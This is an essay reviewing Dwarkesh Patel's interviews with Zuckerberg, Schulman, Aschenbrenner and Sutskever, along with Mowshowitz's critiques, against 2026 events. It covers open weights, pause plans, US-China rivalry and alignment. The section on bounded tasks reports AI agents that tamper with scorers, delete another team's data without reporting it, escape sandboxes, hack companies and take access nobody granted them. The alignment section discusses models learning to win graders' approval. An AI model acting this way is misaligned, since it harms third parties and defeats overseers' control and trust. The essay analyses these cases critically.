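A reader of his April post suggested requiring developers to offer a model through their own servers for a while before releasing its weights. Mowshowitz called this better than nothing, but said a trial with the safeguards on wouldn't show whether releasing the weights was safe.

Zuckerberg's essay accompanying the release bothered Mowshowitz more than the model did. It presented open source as good for everything and didn't mention catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz took it as a pledge to keep releasing models until somebody stopped Meta, though he allowed that the pledge might mean little until Zuckerberg had a reason to hold a model back. He contrasted the essay with the response from Critch, who praised the release but warned that open-sourcing a frontier model would soon be irresponsible.

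The Llama 3 models did not lead to a catastrophe, so Mowshowitz was right about their safety. Ladish said at the time that most real attacks using AI had relied on GPT-4, a closed model, because attackers, like other users, prefer the best model. He thought the 405B model might be the first open model they would choose, and noted that OpenAI could shut down a malicious version of its model while Meta couldn't.

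The prediction about China is harder to judge. Chinese companies caught up with Meta and then overtook it, but Llama may not have helped them much. Arthur Breitman, whom Mowshowitz quoted in July, had no doubt that China could build such a model by itself.

### The second interview

In his second interview with Mark Zuckerberg, in April 2025, Patel suggested that open models had fallen further behind closed ones over the past year. Zuckerberg replied that leaderboards are easy to game, and that open models were on track to become the most used. He said DeepSeek, a Chinese company with less computing power, roughly matched Llama 4 on text but had nothing comparable for images and voice.

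He also worried that other companies would stop releasing weights if Meta stopped. Most had started out closed, he said, and Google's Android had become more closed over time. He warned that a foreign model might write code with hidden weaknesses that its country's intelligence agencies could exploit. The fear is reasonable, but it weakens his comparison with open-source software, because programmers can find flaws by reading source code and nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

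Mowshowitz's response focused on Meta's plans for AI companions. Zuckerberg had said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants about 15. He had also said that when he disagrees with users about what is good for them, the users are usually right. Mowshowitz objected that this second view treats any choice a company talks people into as good for them, even when the company has shaped their options or got them addicted. He thought Meta could build AI friends and therapists that improved people's lives, but didn't expect it to.

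He also complained that Zuckerberg still imagined a future much like the present. AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion* quotes Mowshowitz's later remark that by "superintelligence" Zuckerberg means "cool tricks with smart glasses and LLMs and algorithmic feeds". Someone who expects AI to remain a tool has little reason to plan for a model whose weights are too dangerous to release.

### Open weights in 2026

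Meta now releases the weights of some models but keeps its best ones closed. In September 2026, it would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it released Muse Spark Open, which Lambert (2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*) thinks is the older version 1.2 with extra safety training. Days earlier, Meta had announced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed.

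Mowshowitz was therefore wrong that Meta would keep releasing model weights until somebody stopped it, though his suspicion of empty talk was correct. The policy is close to what Zuckerberg described in April 2024. Commercial motives could explain it as well as safety could, since the models are more of a product now that Meta offers developers access to them. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg still called too much control by one government or company the biggest risk from AI, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

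Meta also has the written framework that Patel and Mowshowitz asked for. Meta says that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds for the most severe risks and showed "strong safeguards". Mowshowitz's 2024 objection still applies to the safeguards, because users can remove them with further training. The thresholds would address his objection only if Meta measured what the model can do after the safeguards are removed.

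Chinese companies make the leading open models. Lambert ranks Muse Spark Open behind Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, which came out in July and August. He says that without Muse Spark Open and Beam, a model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would be better than the best Western one. The best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones.

The licence for Muse Spark Open requires companies that earn more than $20 million a month and use the model in their products to sign a separate agreement. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. This fits Mowshowitz's earlier warning that such terms mostly constrain the companies Meta can enforce them against.

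The clearest benefits so far are commercial. Lambert reports rapid growth both in demand from businesses that want to own their AI and among the companies that host open models. That growth doesn't show whether sharing AI makes everyone more secure, as Zuckerberg claims. The harms are also hard to attribute to open weights. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that a Meta model had hacked another company, but a closed model could do the same.

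The lack of a disaster is more reassuring about some dangers than others. In a later interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison*, Mowshowitz argued that we would get gradual warning of cyberattacks because the easiest targets would be breached first. A biological weapon either can cause a self-sustaining pandemic or can't, so years of harmless releases are much weaker evidence about whether the next model could help somebody make one that can.

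## Whether anyone has a safe plan

### Schulman on an early AGI

Companies that keep their weights private still have to decide what to do if a model becomes dangerous in itself. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024), Patel asked what OpenAI's plan would be if AGI arrived within a year. Schulman didn't expect that, but he said two or three years was possible. His median estimate for when AI would replace him in his job was "maybe five years".

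Schulman's plan was to slow down. OpenAI might not train the next, smarter model, or might train it only in a sandbox (an environment cut off from outside systems). It might also limit how widely it deployed the model it already had. A company that paused alone would fall behind, so the large developers would have to agree on limits. He thought they could, because so few organisations can afford to train the largest models. When Patel asked what everyone would be waiting for during the pause, Schulman said he didn't have a good answer.

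He hoped a pause would never be necessary. He would rather see companies keep releasing models that are each a little better than the last, with safety improving at the same pace, so that they could slow down if something looked frightening. If abilities jumped suddenly instead, he would want several layers of protection, including harsh tests in simulated deployments, a model that resists misuse, and monitoring that catches trouble immediately.

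Schulman was fairly relaxed about instrumental convergence. He said a chatbot that learns from human approval is trained only to write a message people will like, so it has no goal beyond that. An agent that takes many steps with tools might do "a lot of wacky things" to get its result. But he found it hard to imagine why a model with a well-specified task, such as coding an app, would first try to take over the world. He worried more about an instruction like "make money."

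OpenAI had put Schulman in charge of alignment by the time Mowshowitz responded. Mowshowitz was "pleasantly surprised and impressed". He found no good plan, but he thought Schulman was far less confused about lacking one than most people in similar positions. He also said he had never heard a good plan for AGI arriving suddenly at several companies at once.

Mowshowitz's main objection was that Schulman would handle stronger models by scaling up today's messy fixes. Those fixes assume that change is gradual and that old methods keep working, and Mowshowitz expected many such assumptions to fail at the same time once a model was clever enough to get around them. Jan Leike, Schulman's predecessor, had also warned that current techniques would not work on much more capable systems. Mowshowitz also thought Schulman's forecasts were inconsistent, because Schulman expected AI to do his job in five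 years, which would include AI research, yet much of the interview describes assistants that are only somewhat more helpful.

Some LessWrong readers thought this verdict too kind. One noted that Schulman had said only "maybe" to not training the smarter version and not deploying it at scale, precautions the reader considered the bare minimum. This reader suspected that Schulman was guessing and that OpenAI talked about safety without having real plans for it. Another commenter said rewards were already going wrong in ChatGPT. Users had begun offering to tip chatbots for better work, and once those prompts entered the training data, models might learn to slack off when nobody offered a tip.

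The theory about tips is speculative, but the complaint about the maybes is fair. Mowshowitz was comparing Schulman with the other people OpenAI could plausibly have appointed, while the reader was asking whether the plan was adequate to the danger.

### Do bounded tasks stay bounded?

Researchers have since measured how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) lists rates for 20 models, each averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

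The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, so Schulman's expectation holds up well for the best models but not for the worst. Many of these agents did things a person would have known not to do, though none tried to take over the world.

Results are worse on harder tests. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran cybersecurity tests in which it told no model to cheat and counted any step outside the task's scope as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reports that all five models cheated. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor it used can miss cases.

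The real incidents of 2026 are a more serious problem for Schulman's plan. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes unauthorised actions online during a British evaluation. According to *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026), the agents in such incidents had been prompted only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation. It also reports that GPT-6 Astra strayed more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models.

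These agents did on a small scale what Schulman found hard to imagine. Their task was limited to a hacking test, but extra access made the test easier to pass, so they gained powers that nobody had granted them. They also got out of the kind of sandbox he was counting on.

### Aschenbrenner's race

Leopold Aschenbrenner came to the podcast in June 2024 with a much more detailed plan, which he had set out in his paper *Situational Awareness*. He expected the largest computing clusters to keep growing about threefold every year and, within a few years, to produce an AI that could do an AI researcher's job. Companies could copy this AI as often as they liked, without having to train each copy as they would a new employee, and the copies could share what they learned. He thought they might do decades of research in a year, and that a lead of a couple of years could then decide a war.

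He concluded that governments would take charge once they understood this. He thought a company that controlled superintelligence could overthrow its government, so he preferred to trust a state with courts and a legislature. The United States would have to stay ahead of China and build its clusters at home, where no foreign host could seize them. AI companies would have to protect their weights and, even sooner, their algorithms. He said these companies had the security of startups, and that Google DeepMind rated its own security at level 0 on its own scale.

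He thinks a lead would also help with safety, because a country that was years ahead, rather than months, could risk stopping to fix a problem.

Mowshowitz accepted the technical forecast for the sake of argument, since the interview was mostly about what would follow from it. He praised Aschenbrenner's courage in writing down exactly what he believed and called him a "worthy opponent". But he disagreed with him about governments, China and, above all, alignment.

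### Would governments notice in time?

Both men used Covid-19 to support their arguments. Aschenbrenner had expected the American government to let the virus spread until hospitals collapsed. Instead, it shut down the country and spent a huge share of GDP, so he expected a similarly drastic response to AI.

Mowshowitz remembered the same events differently. He said the government acted well after it was too late, and only after people had started cancelling events themselves. Even then it put many other goals ahead of stopping the virus, as its handling of tests and vaccines showed. He also pointed out that Britain and France didn't spend on defence in 1938 as they did in 1940. A government that reacted this late to AI might find it was no longer in charge. He also doubted that Congress could restrain a superintelligence, unless Congress somehow held the keys.

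The delay matters more for AI than it did for Covid-19, because a government that responds late to a virus can still govern and order vaccines.

The best test so far came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that the companies had told the American government first. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their statement, but they had restricted access to the findings.

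This fits Aschenbrenner's forecast well, including its date, since he had said the security services would start paying attention in 2026 or 2027. But the companies told the government about the weaknesses, and the agency reportedly made a request rather than taking charge. Cryptography is also the agency's own speciality, so it needed little persuading that the problem was real. Mowshowitz had distinguished between noticing an issue and treating it as the only issue, and so far the government has done only the first.

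Mowshowitz had concluded from Aschenbrenner's scenario that if events will one day move too fast for anyone to write careful rules, governments should set up ways to see what companies are doing, and to intervene, before that happens. By August 2026, members of Congress were demanding urgent action over the hacking incidents, and the White House had announced a framework for evaluating frontier models. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House isn't releasing the framework publicly. Officials may now be able to see what companies are doing, as Mowshowitz wanted, but outsiders can't judge how well.

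### Could America and China cooperate?

Aschenbrenner said a deal with China would be great but wouldn't last, because either side could gain so much by breaking it. He proposed instead that America get so far ahead that everyone could see it would win, and then offer China respect and a share of the benefits.

Mowshowitz questioned whether breaking a deal would be so easy, since data centres are large physical structures and each side might be able to watch the other's. He admitted that he had no foolproof scheme, but thought it crazy not to try very hard to find one. If cooperation failed, he thought American unwillingness would be the more likely cause. He also expected China to find Aschenbrenner's offer humiliating, because it would confirm America's lead for good. He worried that publishing the plan would give Chinese officials little hope of a deal and good reason to steal American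 secrets quickly. Aschenbrenner replied to a similar point from Patel that China already knew, and that America needed waking up.

Aschenbrenner was too optimistic about America's lead over China. He thought that if American companies kept their secrets, China would need years to reinvent their methods, and he attributed its early progress to American open weights. The best Chinese open models are now only months behind the best closed ones. However, the companies never protected their secrets as he wanted, so his plan was never properly tested.

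Mowshowitz wants America to keep its lead too. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi's Mic Works*, he explained why he didn't expect Chinese companies to catch up soon, even with much more computing power. In his response to Aschenbrenner, he said America should be using immigration to recruit Chinese AI researchers who don't want their government to win, and complained that Aschenbrenner's plan left this out. Trying to stay ahead is consistent with wanting a deal, because the leading country has more to offer in negotiations. But Chinese officials may find it hard to distinguish this approach from Aschenbrenner's.

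Recent steps mostly suggest rivalry. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which would restrict companies from deploying some models abroad (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, which is at least a concern China and the US share.

Diplomacy is also slow. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments agreed in November, after 13 years of discussion, to start writing rules for autonomous weapons, and gave experts two years to produce a text. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, which supports Mowshowitz's suspicion about American reluctance. If Patel's latest forecast is right, AI will match the best human AI researchers at about the time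 the experts finish, and a treaty on superintelligence would be much harder to write than these rules.

### Is alignment an engineering problem?

Aschenbrenner called alignment a technical problem with a technical solution. He and Patel agreed that GPT-4 was already fairly well aligned, and he expected the trouble to start when developers trained agents on long tasks. Developers would then have to add constraints, such as not lying or committing fraud. People could enforce these by grading the agents' work until it became too complex for them to judge. By then, automated researchers could help solve the rest of the problem, and at first developers might check on them by reading their written reasoning.

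Mowshowitz found this part of the interview "super frustrating". He argued that grading removes only the faults graders notice, and that a model can learn to win approval in ways nobody intended. He thought alignment was perhaps the worst job to delegate to an AI, because it involves everything and can fail in many ways.

He also thought extra time would help only if alignment was moderately hard. If it was easy, nobody would need the time, and if developers had only one chance and inadequate methods, they would fail anyway.

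His other argument applies even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants. People would still compete, and those who handed more decisions to their AIs would beat those who handed over fewer, until humans no longer controlled much. Patel had put a version of this to Schulman, arguing that firms that kept people involved in decisions would lose to firms that didn't. Schulman answered that regulation would have to forbid firms with no humans in charge, and that every country or every model provider would need to agree to it. Mowshowitz offered one hope on Aschenbrenner's behalf, that people with superintelligent advisers might design better rules than anyone can think of now.

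The disagreement over alignment matters because it can reverse the advice. If alignment is ordinary engineering, losing to China is the main danger and America should hurry, but if it is much harder, hurrying could lead either country to build AI it can't control. Aschenbrenner wanted to keep alignment methods secret, since China could use them to control its own AIs. Mowshowitz thought this secrecy would guarantee an all-out race.

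The cheating figures partly support Aschenbrenner. He was right that long tasks would cause trouble, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% suggests that ordinary work by developers makes a big difference. Even within Google, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private, so developers can't easily train models to pass them.

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, Mowshowitz responds to Greenblatt's view that careful execution and enough incremental safety work would lead to good outcomes. Mowshowitz thinks that attempts to fix problems with current methods make those problems subtler and more insidious. If so, measured cheating would fall whether the problem was going away or only getting harder to detect. He still believes there is a way out, but expects it to be extremely hard to find on the first try.

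### Sutskever's age of research

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI shortly before Schulman took over alignment there, now runs Safe Superintelligence, a research company with no product. In *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Patel asked how the company would make superintelligence go well.

Sutskever began with the technical problem that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. A second student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. He suspected that companies make this problem worse by choosing training tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to pass.

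He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, when companies could improve their models by adding data and computing power. But the data is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He therefore thought the field was returning to an age of research, in which progress depends on new ideas. He said he had ideas about generalisation but couldn't discuss them freely. He expected a system that learns as well as a person to arrive in 5 to 20 years.

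Sutskever imagined that system starting out as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old, then going out and learning to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel pointed out that if copies of it learned every job at once and pooled what they had learned, the result would be a superintelligence even without self-improvement.

Sutskever suggested that if an AI learns or pursues human values unreliably, that could be a case of poor generalisation. He wanted companies to build AI that cares about all sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI would be sentient too, and people seem to empathise with others using the same brain circuits they use to model themselves. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs. Sutskever conceded that care for all sentient life might not be the best aim, and said it would help to cap the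 power of the strongest systems, though he wasn't sure how to do it.

He had also come to put more weight on gradual release. People can't imagine powerful AI, he said, so companies have to show it to them. He predicted that governments and the public would then want to act, that AI companies would become much more paranoid, and that fierce competitors would work together on safety. Patel made a good argument for the same approach, saying that aeroplanes and Linux became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them.

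In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Mowshowitz called this a strategy of "muddle through". He argued that by the time everyone can see how powerful AI is, it will probably be too late to steer it. Patel's examples don't answer this, because engineers can fix the next plane after a crash. Mowshowitz saw no reason to expect humans to stay in control, or to survive long, if AIs didn't care about humans in particular. He also thought companies could agree on what an AI should care about without a workable way to make it care.

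Mowshowitz gave Sutskever "big points" for acknowledging that nobody knows a great solution. Sutskever had described a future where everyone has an AI that earns their money and argues for them in politics, and had noticed that people would then stop taking part themselves. His only answer, which he said he didn't like, was for people to become part AI. Mowshowitz agreed about the problem, which he had also raised with Aschenbrenner, but didn't think merging with AI would solve it.

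Mowshowitz's summary got one example backwards. Sutskever described a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and became extremely bad at making decisions, taking hours to choose his socks. Mowshowitz reported that "in many ways things remained fine", and a reader corrected him in the comments. Another reader noted that forecasting superintelligence in 5 to 20 years is convenient for Sutskever's company, because it couldn't catch up with its rivals if superintelligence came sooner, and investors might not wait if it came later.

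Sutskever also expected current methods to "go some distance and then peter out". Mowshowitz thought progress was unlikely to stall for long, and he has been right so far, since METR found a year later that Anthropic's models were improving faster. Sutskever gave no date for the stall, so his prediction could still prove correct.

Sutskever's prediction about cooperation has held up better. Mowshowitz had replied that companies weren't becoming more responsible as AI advanced, but when AI models found weaknesses in cryptography, two fierce competitors warned the government, withheld their methods and published a joint statement. They could do this because the weaknesses were easy to recognise as dangerous and the models were still unreleased. The companies would have less evidence to act on if a model behaved well in every test and became dangerous only after release.
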